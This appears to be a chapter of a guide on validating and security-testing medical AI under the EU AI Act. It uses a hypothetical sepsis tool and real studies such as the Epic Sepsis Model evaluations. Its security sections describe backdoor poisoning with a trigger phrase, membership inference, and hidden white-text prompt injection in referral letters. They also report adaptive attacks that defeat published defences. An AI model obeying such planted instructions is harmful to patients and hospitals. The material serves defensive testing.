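The easiest test to run uses held-out data, which are records that the provider sets aside before training the model. A good result shows that the model has learned something general and not only memorised its training cases. But the test is easy to spoil. If the training data include an earlier stay by a patient in the held-out data, the model may partly recognise that patient. A provider that compares many versions on the same held-out records and keeps the best one also selects for luck. If 20 versions each had a true detection rate of 80% and made unrelated errors, the best would score about 85% on 200 patients. The real effect is smaller because versions of one model tend to make similar errors, but the provider should still reserve a final set of records and use it only once.

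Held-out records usually come from the hospitals that supplied the training data, so they contain the same shorthand and measurement habits. External data come from hospitals that had no part in development, so they are harder to get but much better evidence of how the tool will perform for a new customer.

A tool can pass either kind of test overall and still perform poorly for a small group. One in ten of the hospital's sepsis patients needs an interpreter, so a test with 400 sepsis patients would include about 40 who do. If the tool detected 24 of the 40, the interval would run from 45% to 74%, and the tool would clearly fail its criterion for these patients. If the test included only 20 such patients and the tool detected 14, the interval would run from 48% to 85%. The provider could not tell whether the tool met the criterion for them, and would have to deliberately recruit more. A provider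 that checks 20 groups at the 95% level should also expect about one to look unusual by chance, which it could mistake for a real difference.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

The Epic Sepsis Model is a real product, unlike the tool in the running example. Its developer, Epic Systems, supplies electronic patient records to more than half of US hospitals and health systems, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the model. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic built the model using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems.

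Epic told customers that its sepsis model had an AUROC of at least 0.76. AUROC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The University of Michigan's health system had a licence for the model but knew of no independent test of it. Researchers there published one in 2021.

Researchers tested Epic's sepsis model on the records of 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. They identified sepsis from clinical signs as well as diagnostic codes, and counted an alert whenever the model's score reached 6, which was within Epic's recommended range. The model's AUROC was 0.63.

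| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only about one alert in eight was right. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, it flagged 183 who had not received antibiotics in time. Among the patients it missed, 60% received antibiotics in time because staff had noticed the illness without its help.

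Epic disputed the findings in a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that a higher one would suit ward doctors and nurses because it would cause fewer false alarms. Epic added that hospitals need to tune the model before use, and that in real time the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. It also pointed to a study of 11,500 patients in South Carolina that associated the model with a 4% reduction in deaths from sepsis.

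The point about the 183 patients is fair, since a tool that misses most cases can still help if it finds some that staff overlook. The point about thresholds is weaker. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model would have missed at least as many patients. The AUROC would have stayed the same, because it covers every possible threshold.

Much of the disagreement came from how each side defined sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained that Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that doctors had already recognised. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a researcher accepts that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but considers its definition imprecise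 and not the one that matters to patients. A hospital that saw only the figure of 0.76 could not have known which definition it was based on.

In later tests elsewhere, the model's AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, as Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

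Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems, using data collected after the model went into service. To compare the sites, they set each site's threshold so that the model detected 60% of cases.

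| Health system | AUROC | Threshold score | Share of flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The old version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the sites, and the new version did better at every one. But if Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have detected fewer than 60% of its cases, so Wong and colleagues advise each hospital to run its own test. They also checked results by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found no group for which the model did disproportionately badly.

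Even these figures are better than a hospital would experience, for two reasons. Epic advises against relying on the scores in a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that time. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as undetected, the detection rate there falls from 60% to about 42%. The definition of sepsis also required a doctor to have ordered cultures and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody treated would count as not having it.

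In August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version, four years after the Michigan study.

### Changing the inputs and breaking the connections

A provider can test how a tool handles changed conditions before they occur by altering real patient records and running the tool again. Both runs use the same patients, so testers can see exactly which patients no longer trigger an alarm.

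For the sepsis tool, testers might delete temperatures, swap digits or replace one abbreviation with another. These alterations may be simpler than the errors in real records. Deleting temperatures at random assumes that every patient's is equally likely to be missing, but nurses are more likely to skip the measurement for patients who look well, or on the busiest nights. The missing blood counts at Michigan were not random either, so it is better to copy the pattern of gaps from real wards.

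The same problem affects tests of distribution shift, which is a difference between the patients or records in development and those in use. Rewriting old notes in a new shorthand isolates one cause and takes little work. Real notes from the new doctors are more convincing because those doctors may also see different patients or work different hours. But if detection falls on the real notes, the provider has to work out which difference is responsible, and running both tests helps with that.

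A stress test raises the load, for instance by sending the tool twice the usual number of admissions, as might happen during a flu epidemic. In fault injection, testers break something on purpose, such as the link to the laboratory. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) includes both among the checks it proposes for Article 15, but it treats the handover to a human after a failure as a control, which means an assessor confirms that the mechanism exists. A hospital should also cut the connection one night, after warning the staff on duty, to see how long they take to start their own checks.

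*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) applied similar methods to AI agents, testing 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The tasks were 165 questions that required skills such as web browsing and file handling, and 26 airline customer-service requests. The researchers ran each task five times unchanged, and also ran the tasks with reworded instructions, with simulated faults, and with changes to the format of the data.

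Most models performed well despite faults and changes of format. Rewording reduced performance more. On the general questions, several models did much worse when the instructions contained typing errors and abbreviations, although the meaning was the same. The researchers call this counterintuitive, since one might expect technical failures to have a greater effect.

This may be partly because the faults were mild. The researchers gave each call to an outside tool a 20% chance of a fault, but under their published recovery rule about nine in ten faults cleared within three attempts, so lasting failures affected only about 2% of calls. They acknowledge that their changes cover only some of the conditions agents face in practice.

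A test that rewords the input works only if the new version means the same as the old. In medical notes, dropping "no" from "no fever" reverses the meaning, so a clinician should check the reworded notes before anyone attributes an error to the tool.

Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness as accuracy after the change divided by accuracy before it. This ratio is convenient for comparing models but unsafe as an acceptance criterion, because a tool that detected only half of the cases both times would score a perfect 1. If the sepsis tool detected 340 of 400 cases with the usual shorthand and 300 with the new one, its ratio of 0.88 would look good, but it would detect only 75% of cases and fail to meet its claim.

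### Running an agent more than once

Suppose the provider adds an agent that collects each patient's latest laboratory results eight times a day. If each attempt succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all eight succeed is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. More than half of patients would have at least one gap in their results each day.

If an agent succeeds with probability *p*, all of *k* attempts succeed with probability pᵏ, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which is almost 100% for this agent. A developer could truthfully advertise either number. The second is useful to a programmer who can try again and keep the best answer, but only the first is relevant to the patients.

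An average can also hide two very different agents.

| Agent | Average success | Tasks on which all eight runs succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Has a 90% chance on every task | 90% | 43% |
| Always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth | 90% | 90% |

The second agent is easier to work with because staff can learn which task to do themselves. A tester who ran each task only once could not tell the two agents apart.

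Real agents fall between these extremes. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents in 12 configurations on 500 real software problems, with ten attempts per problem in each configuration, or 60,000 runs in all. One agent solved 34.4% of the problems on an average attempt. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time. If every problem had been equally hard for it, it would have solved about 0.5% every time, so it could solve some problems dependably, while its success on many others depended on luck.

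An agent's overall score also varied between runs with identical settings, with a gap of 2.2 to 6 percentage points between its best and worst runs. The gap remained even when the researchers turned off random word choice, because of small effects such as rounding and the way servers group requests. If a company reports an improvement of two or three points from one run, the improvement may be due to chance.

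A model's overall score can stay steady while its results on individual tasks vary from run to run. *AgentLens* (2026) describes five identical runs of a mid-range model in which the overall score had a standard deviation of less than one point out of 100. Of the 32 scenarios, the model passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and passed the other 16 only sometimes. On the 34 hard tasks in *ORAgentBench* (2026), an agent solved 11 at least once in three runs, but only one in all three.

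It is less clear whether better models solve this problem. Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy rose steadily over 24 months while overall reliability improved only a little, and that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. That conclusion depends on how they combined their measures, one of which gives a perfect score for consistent outcomes to an agent that fails every time. Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, used newer models, including GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, to find the causes of faults in computer systems. On their 90 cases, a stronger model mainly improved reliability, meaning how much of its accuracy recurred from one attempt to the next. The reliability of the latest models may therefore be catching up with their accuracy, at least on some tasks, but a provider still has to measure this on its own tasks.

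When testers have no answer key, checking whether an agent uses its tools consistently across repeated runs may be an inexpensive way to spot likely errors. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, found that 90.2% of results were correct where agents used the same tools in the same order each time, compared with 61.2% where the choice or order of tools varied. Variation in the details agents passed to the tools made no significant difference.

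### Tasks, runs and hospitals

Repeated runs reveal inconsistency, but they do not replace more tasks. With M tasks and N runs of each, the variance of the average score is

(B + W/N) ÷ M

where B is the variance in true success rates between tasks and W is the average variance between runs of the same task. More runs reduce only the second term. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, Milletarì and Kundu obtained an average success rate of 48%. The correct standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, was 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks gave 2.5 points, which makes the result look almost three times as precise as it was. One run on each of 400 different tasks would have justified roughly that smaller figure, though it would not have shown which tasks the agent solves only sometimes.

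Hospitals are like tasks in this respect. In the study of Epic's second version, each site had so many patients that the 95% interval for its AUROC was only about 0.01 either side of the result, but the results ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across sites. Data from another 50,000 patients in Michigan would have done almost nothing to help predict how the model would perform at the next hospital to install it. A provider with a fixed budget should therefore usually prefer a few hundred sepsis patients from each of several hospitals to thousands from one.

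The test tasks may be faulty. Earlier researchers had found errors, such as wrong answers in the key and ambiguous instructions, in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Accuracy rose for all the agents once the faulty tasks were dropped. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* adds that rankings of agents, and decisions to deploy them, can change with the choice of tasks, their difficulty and the judge that marks the answers. Before trusting a published benchmark, a provider should have someone read a sample of the tasks and mark the answers by hand.

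### Trials in real conditions

A hospital can run a silent trial to learn how a tool handles late or half-finished notes, which it cannot learn from stored records. The tool reads live records, but nobody on the ward sees its alarms. Doctors treat patients as usual, so the tool cannot influence the outcomes against which the hospital judges it. However, a silent trial does not show whether nurses would respond to the alarms, or would stop checking patients for themselves.

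Only a visible trial can show that, but its results are harder to interpret. Wong and colleagues collected their data after doctors had started to receive alerts from the new version. An alert may prompt a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics that then count as evidence of sepsis, which would make the model look more accurate than it is. They would have preferred to test both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. It is sensible to test a new tool silently first, then make its alarms visible on one or two wards while the nurses keep up their own rounds.

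Visible trials need more patients than people expect. The sepsis tool's estimated risk stays within its limit only if staff overlook no more than about 13% of the patients the tool misses. Suppose the hospital runs a trial for a year and finds that staff overlook 12 of 120 such patients, or 10%. The interval runs from 6% to 17%, so the true rate could still be above 13%. Combining the same result from four hospitals would narrow the interval to about 8% to 13%, which is only just enough, assuming their staff behave alike.

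### What robustness costs

Making a system more robust can make it worse at something else. Owotogbe and colleagues list accuracy, speed, fairness, privacy, ease of use and cost among the things that may suffer. For example, if the provider retrains the sepsis tool on more kinds of shorthand, detection might rise from 40% to 70% among patients whose doctors use the new shorthand but fall from 80% to 78% among the rest.

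| Sepsis patients whose doctors use the new shorthand | Total detected before retraining | Total detected after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 20 of 600 | 472 | 466 |
| 100 of 600 | 440 | 460 |

Retraining increases the total number of cases caught only if the new shorthand affects more than about 38 of the 600 patients. Even if it affects 100, the retrained tool would miss ten more of the other 500 than before, and somebody has to decide whether that is acceptable. The provider could instead lower the alarm threshold. This would catch more cases in both groups but also cause more false alarms, which take up nurses' time.

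Tests also cost money, particularly for agents, because running every task ten times costs about ten times as much as running it once. Developers therefore cannot test every condition, and success under one condition does not reliably predict success under another. The models that Rabanser and colleagues tested recovered well from faults, but some performed poorly when instructions were reworded. Different conditions also affect different parts of the sepsis tool. A new shorthand affects how it reads notes, a missing temperature affects its calculation, and a network failure affects whether anybody sees the alarm. Ten tests with different spelling mistakes would examine only how the tool reads notes.

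Conditions can also occur together. Five conditions, each present or absent, give 32 combinations. If the provider wanted 400 real sepsis patients for each combination, it would need 12,800, more than the hospital sees in 21 years. It can reuse the same patients for changes it makes artificially, and concentrate on combinations that its hazard analysis suggests are both likely and harmful, such as unfamiliar shorthand on an understaffed night. The instructions for use should list the conditions the provider tested and the important ones it did not, so that the hospital knows when the figure of 80% no longer applies.

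## Testing resistance to attack

An attacker, unlike a typing error or a new shorthand, deliberately looks for an input that makes the system fail and, once the provider blocks it, looks for another. Suppose the sepsis tool reads 9,999 of 10,000 altered referral letters correctly. That is an excellent robustness result, but a poor security result if an attacker can find the one letter the tool misreads and send it every week. Average performance is therefore weak evidence of security. A security test result is more useful when it includes who attacked the system and how hard they tried.

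Nolte and colleagues point out that the AI Act treats resistance to attack as cybersecurity, while machine learning researchers call resistance to crafted inputs "adversarial robustness". A hospital that reads "tested for robustness" in a brochure should therefore ask the provider whether the tests included attacks.

### Writing a threat model

A threat model is a written description of the attackers a system should withstand, covering their aims, knowledge, access and budget. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025) sorts aims into three groups: stopping a system from working, making it give wrong outputs, and extracting private information. It calls an attack "white-box" if the attacker knows everything about the system, "black-box" if they know little or nothing, and "grey-box" in between.

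For the sepsis tool, two entries might look like this:

| | Letter writer | Data thief |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Silence the alarm, or set it off | Learn whose records trained the model |
| Knowledge | Knows that the tool reads referral letters | Has read the provider's technical description |
| Access | Can send letters but cannot see the tool's response | Can enter invented patients with a stolen password and see their risk scores |
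| Budget | 100 letters a year | 50,000 queries in a weekend |

The letter writer could be a relative who wants to set off the alarm so that a patient is seen sooner. A provider that considered only extortionists would probably not test for that.

It is safer to assume that attackers know the defences, because manuals leak and employees change jobs. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked a defence that runs a model a second time on a harmless task and raises a warning if the model takes the same actions both times. Their attack succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the defence and 95% with it.

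Test results, as well as the test plan, should state the attacker's budget, such as the number of attempts allowed. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), the attacker could query the defended agent for up to ten rounds, so a defence that held might still have failed in the eleventh. The same benchmark includes attackers who refine a web page against one agent and then use it on another that they have never queried. An attacker without access to the target could likewise practise on a similar model.

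### The attacks to test for

Article 15 of the AI Act names four main kinds of attack. In data poisoning, an attacker inserts or changes training records. A crude version makes the model worse for everyone, and ordinary tests would probably reveal it. A backdoor is harder to find. The attacker adds records in which a rare phrase always appears with "no sepsis", and the model learns not to raise an alert when a note contains that phrase. The tool would still detect 80% of cases in testing, because ordinary notes don't contain the phrase. Testers can poison a copy of the training data to see whether the provider's checks detect the false records, and how many it takes to change the model.

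The standards body ETSI warns that developers are likely to discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. Its European standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), therefore requires them to document how they obtained public training data and where it came from.

Model poisoning can reach the provider through a supplier's component. The draft EU standard prEN 18282, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence*, also describes model files with hidden code that runs when a computer loads them. ETSI requires developers to release cryptographic hashes, short codes calculated from a file's contents that change if anyone alters the file. A matching hash shows that the provider received the file the developer released, but not that the developer's copy was clean. ETSI therefore requires organisations to repeat the evaluations of any released model they intend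 to use.

An adversarial example is an input with a small change that causes a large, unwanted change in the output. NIST's examples include stickers that make a vision system misread a road sign. For the sepsis tool, an attacker might shift several of a patient's measurements slightly, so that no single value looks odd. But anyone who can edit hospital records could do harm more simply, such as by deleting an allergy. For this tool, protecting the records probably matters more than hardening the model against small shifts.

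Membership inference is a confidentiality attack in which an attacker finds out whether a person's record was in the training data. This could reveal that the person was once in intensive care. Testers can take 500 patients from the training data and 500 from elsewhere, then measure how often an attack tells them apart, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Model extraction copies a model by sending it many inputs and recording the outputs. ETSI suggests limiting the rate of queries to make this harder.

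Article 15's phrase "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake" is probably broad enough to cover prompt injection, although the article does not mention it. An attacker can type instructions into the system (direct injection) or put them in material that the system will read later, such as a web page (indirect injection). The attack works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as the same kind of text, and can mistake one for the other.

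Suppose the provider extends the sepsis tool so that a large language model reads referral letters. An attacker could add a line to a letter in white type on a white background, telling the model to rate the patient's risk as low. The doctor would not see this line, but the model would read it. The attacker needs no password or access to the hospital's computers, so the provider should test for this attack early.

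### Red teaming by people and programs

In manual red teaming, people try to make the system misbehave. In automated red teaming, a program does this, often a second language model. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) describes how such a program writes a prompt, reads the reply and revises its next attempt. The program needs no access to the target model's internals. A provider can rerun it after every update at little cost, but people are better at thinking of approaches that nobody programmed.

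Nasr and colleagues compared automated search with human attackers, using an online competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios, their automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one participant succeeded in every scenario. The comparison favours the humans because only one of them had to succeed, but a system on the open internet also has to withstand every attacker.

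For the sepsis tool, the red team should include a nurse as well as security specialists, because the nurse can judge whether staff would notice a suspicious alarm or an unexpected silence. The team should record:

- the version of the tool, its settings and the defences in operation;
- the attacker's knowledge, access and budget;
- every attempt, including the failures;
- what the system did, as well as what it wrote;
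- who or what judged whether the attack had succeeded;
- whether the attack, or a variation on it, still works after the fix.

Many testers use another AI model to judge the results, and that model can make mistakes or be fooled by the same attacks. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand.

Some developers do no security testing. *On the security and privacy of LLMs in Mobility* (Conti, Perinello and Salviati, 2026) reviewed 35 studies that used language models in transport, and only one included even a partial vulnerability assessment. Most of these were research projects rather than products, so commercial providers may do better.

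### Counting the attempts

An attacker who makes *k* independent attempts, each with a chance *p* of success, has a chance of 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ of succeeding at least once, the same formula as for an agent.

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 4.7% | 38% | 99% |

A provider that reports "99% of attacks blocked" may therefore be describing a system that a patient attacker will probably break within a day.

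Testers have to measure the success rate at 100 attempts rather than calculate it from the rate at one, because real attempts are not independent. The security firm Gray Swan tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, with strong prompt injections. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the success rate was 4.7% for a single attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. The formula for independent attempts would have predicted 99% within 100. Some scenarios probably resist almost everything, so repeated attempts on them add little. In other cases the formula could underestimate the success rate, because an attacker who learns from each failure gets better.

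The setting can matter as much as the number of attempts. VentureBeat reported that injections against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model used a computer through its graphical interface, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. A hospital should therefore ask for results from a setting like its own. It may not get them, because when VentureBeat compared the safety documents of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta in 2026, only Anthropic's showed how success rose with repeated attempts.

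Whether one success is enough depends on the attacker's aim. Suppose each hidden instruction has a 1% chance of working. An attacker who wants the tool to reveal its patient list has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 letters, and one success exposes every patient. If the attacker wants to silence alarms instead, 100 letters about randomly chosen patients would include about six with sepsis. The tool would normally detect about five of them, so the attacker should expect to silence about 0.05 alarms. For this tool, an injection that leaks data is a much greater danger than one that hides a random patient's illness, unless the attacker can choose a patient who is already ill.

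### Published defences against attackers who adapt

Researchers often test a defence on a fixed collection of old attacks. Nasr and colleagues, who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, designed new attacks for each of 12 published defences. The attack success rates originally reported for most of these defences were near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

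| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text and tells the model to follow it | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| PIGuard | Filters out suspicious inputs | 71% |

Fixed attacks succeeded against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching as little as 1% of the time, and against MetaSecAlign 2% of the time. A provider that tested only with fixed attacks would have concluded that it had solved the problem.

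These results show that the defences can fail, but not how much computing power is needed to break them. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers plenty and did not try to measure the minimum needed. An attacker with few resources might give up. Still, another team has found the same pattern. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses* cites a separate study that evaluated eight defences against indirect injection, and attackers bypassed all of them.

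Newer models resist attacks better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Claude Opus 5 withstood every attack in 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own test. Even if attackers chose their scenarios at random, which they don't, that result would be compatible with a true success rate of about 2%. In a more general test by Gray Swan, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against the earlier Opus 4.8. The Decoder also reports that OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

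### Layers and permissions

Developers generally reply that no single filter has to stop every attack. Nasr and colleagues partly agree. They call filters a "useful—but limited" component of a broader defence, because filters are easy to install and they block unsophisticated attacks.

Several layers of defence give more protection if they fail for different reasons. If three filters each let through 10% of attacks independently, only 0.1% would pass all three. But filters trained on similar examples tend to let through the same attacks. Many of the successful attacks in Nasr and colleagues' tests looked like routine office instructions, which a filter cannot block without also blocking legitimate messages. Their attacks still worked against several filters combined.

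Limiting an AI system's permissions reduces the damage a successful attack can do. ETSI requires organisations to give an AI system only those permissions on other systems that it needs to function. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), commenting on a case in which 6,000 attempted attacks had failed, still advises against using a system in production where an injection could cause irreversible damage. He points out that a more sophisticated attacker might have succeeded.

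The provider of the sepsis tool could apply this advice in two ways. It could let the part that reads a letter see only that patient's record and send nothing outside the hospital. A hidden instruction then could not extract the patient list, even if the tool followed it. The provider could also let the text of a letter raise a patient's risk score but never lower it. The letter writer could still cause false alarms but could not suppress a correct one. However, honest letters sometimes contain good reasons to lower the score, such as a harmless explanation for a fast pulse. The tool would therefore flag more patients without sepsis, and nurses already spend more than 300 hours a year on false alarms.

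### Certified robustness

Red teaming can find attacks that work, but it can't prove that no others exist. Certified robustness offers a mathematical guarantee, though only for a precisely defined kind of change. NIST lists randomised smoothing among the promising techniques.

The method makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and takes the most common answer. If an attacker shifts the original input a little, the cloud of noisy copies shifts by the same amount. The old and new clouds still largely overlap, so the vote can change only so much. For a model with two possible answers, the answer cannot change as long as the shift is smaller than the radius

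R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p is the share of noisy copies that give the winning answer, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Testers estimate p from a sample and use a cautious lower limit.

Suppose the provider expresses each of a patient's measurements in standard deviations, adds noise with σ = 0.5, and finds that at least 90% of the noisy copies trigger an alarm. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64 standard deviations. If one standard deviation of temperature is 0.8 °C, an attacker who changes only the temperature must move it by at least 0.5 °C to silence the alarm. An attacker who changes four measurements equally must move each by at least 0.32 standard deviations, because the radius applies to the combined (Euclidean) distance.

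More noise does not necessarily give a stronger guarantee. With σ = 1, the noise might make so many ill patients look well that only 70% of copies triggered an alarm. The radius would then shrink to 0.52, and the tool would probably be less accurate for everyone. NIST also reports that the method reduces accuracy.

The guarantee has other limits. It ensures that the answer will not change, even when that answer is wrong, as in a missed case. It does not cover an attacker replacing a temperature of 39 °C with 37 °C, because that change is far outside the radius. Distance is also of little use for text, because a tiny edit can reverse the meaning, while a hidden instruction adds a whole sentence. Researchers have developed versions for text, but each covers only a specified type of edit, such as replacing words with synonyms. None of these guarantees protects against poisoned training data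 or a stolen model.

### Security across the life cycle

A test of the finished tool can miss weaknesses that arise earlier or later. The provider depends on suppliers for software, training data and perhaps a language model, so it needs an inventory of these components and a way to check each one. It also has to restrict access to the model's weights, because a thief who copied them could practise attacks without any limit on attempts or any record in the provider's logs.

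After release, outsiders will find weaknesses that the provider missed. ETSI requires developers and operators to publish a clear policy for reporting vulnerabilities, so that a researcher who discovers a dangerous letter knows whom to tell. They must also have tested plans for incidents and recovery. Developers must supply security updates where possible and have a contingency plan for when they cannot.

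The number of updates is growing. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that large technology companies now fix hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update and the Linux kernel project fixed more than a thousand in one month. A provider that repeated every clinical test before each of these updates would leave the tool exposed for weeks. The provider could instead prepare a short test for routine software fixes and keep the full set for changes to the model. ETSI recommends that developers treat every major update as a new version and test its security again.

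Three documents can help a provider to organise this work:

| Document | Status | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's attack taxonomy | Voluntary, published March 2025 | Common terms for attacks, with the limits of known defences |
| ETSI's standard, EN 304 223 | European Standard, adopted December 2025 | Baseline requirements from design to disposal |
| CEN-CENELEC's draft, prEN 18282 | Out for comment since May 2026, publication planned for January 2027 | Support for the security part of Article 15 |

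ETSI's standard is the most practical of the three today, though following it does not create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. It distinguishes duties from recommendations. For example, developers "shall" test every system they release, but only "should" use independent testers. A hospital that wants independent testing therefore has to ask for it in the contract.

CEN-CENELEC's draft covers testing in more detail, with separate clauses on poisoning, adversarial and confidentiality tests, assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, red teaming and acceptance criteria. It doesn't guarantee protection against all possible attacks, and it lets providers substitute other measures if they can justify them. It also leaves out conventional cybersecurity, such as passwords and network protection, so a provider could meet the whole draft and still lose patient data through an old server.

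### Why threat models expire

On 24 November 2026, the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the attackers combine red-teaming software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The resulting agents work faster than people, search exhaustively, learn immediately from failure and cost little to run.

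The NCSC found that these agents exploit weaknesses that were already known. It thinks ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen, and the agents are noisy enough to detect easily, at least for now. A forgotten access key is therefore probably a more urgent problem for the hospital than a cleverly written letter.

The rise still makes older threat models misleading, mainly in their assumptions about attackers' budgets. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will leave attackers' goals much the same but increase their speed, scale and efficiency. Suppose the sepsis tool's provider assumed in the spring that an attacker would make 20 attempts on the tool's network interface, each with a 0.1% chance of success, which gave a 2% chance of a break-in. If an agent can make 2,000 independent attempts for the same money, the chance rises to 86%, even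 though the tool's code is unchanged.

ETSI recommends regular reviews of threat models, and requires organisations to address new risks whenever somebody adds or changes a setting. The provider should also reassess the risk after a warning like the NCSC's, by raising the number of attempts its threat model assumes an attacker can make and repeating the red-team tests with that number.

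## Assessing general-purpose models and deciding on release

The provider of the sepsis tool can list its hazards because the tool has one job. The large language model that reads referral letters for it can also write software, draft contracts and explain chemistry, and the model's developer cannot know who will use it or for what. Article 9 of the AI Act starts from an intended purpose and its foreseeable misuse. This model's intended purpose is almost any task that involves text, so a list of risk scenarios would never be complete. The model also has no single failure rate, since it may read letters well and calculate doses badly.

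Developers of the most capable models start with a few catastrophic outcomes, such as an attack with a biological weapon, and work out what a model would have to be able to do to make each one much more likely. They call this ability a capability threshold. They test their models for it and decide in advance which safeguards a model needs once it crosses the threshold. A company's written rules for this process are its frontier safety framework.

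The method covers only the worst harms. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks an area of ability only if, among other conditions, it is measurable and the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. A model that misreads "no fever" as "fever" crosses no threshold, however many hospitals use it, so the provider of the sepsis tool still has to test the model as part of its own product.

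### The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

| | Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025, which OpenAI plans to revise | 3.0, September 2025 |
| Thresholds | Help with known chemical or biological weapons; help with novel ones; sabotage by AI systems; automated research | "High" and "Critical" levels in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement | "Critical capability levels" for misuse, AI research and misalignment |
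| Timing of assessments | Risk report every three to six months, with extra analyses in between | During development and before release | Regular intervals, with an alert threshold |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, on the advice of an internal safety group | Internal governance councils |
| After a crossing | Stronger safeguards and a stronger argument for safety, but no unconditional pause | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too | A response plan that the councils approve |

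OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High in cybersecurity if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. At Critical, OpenAI's rules require it to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. A board committee oversees the leaders' decisions.

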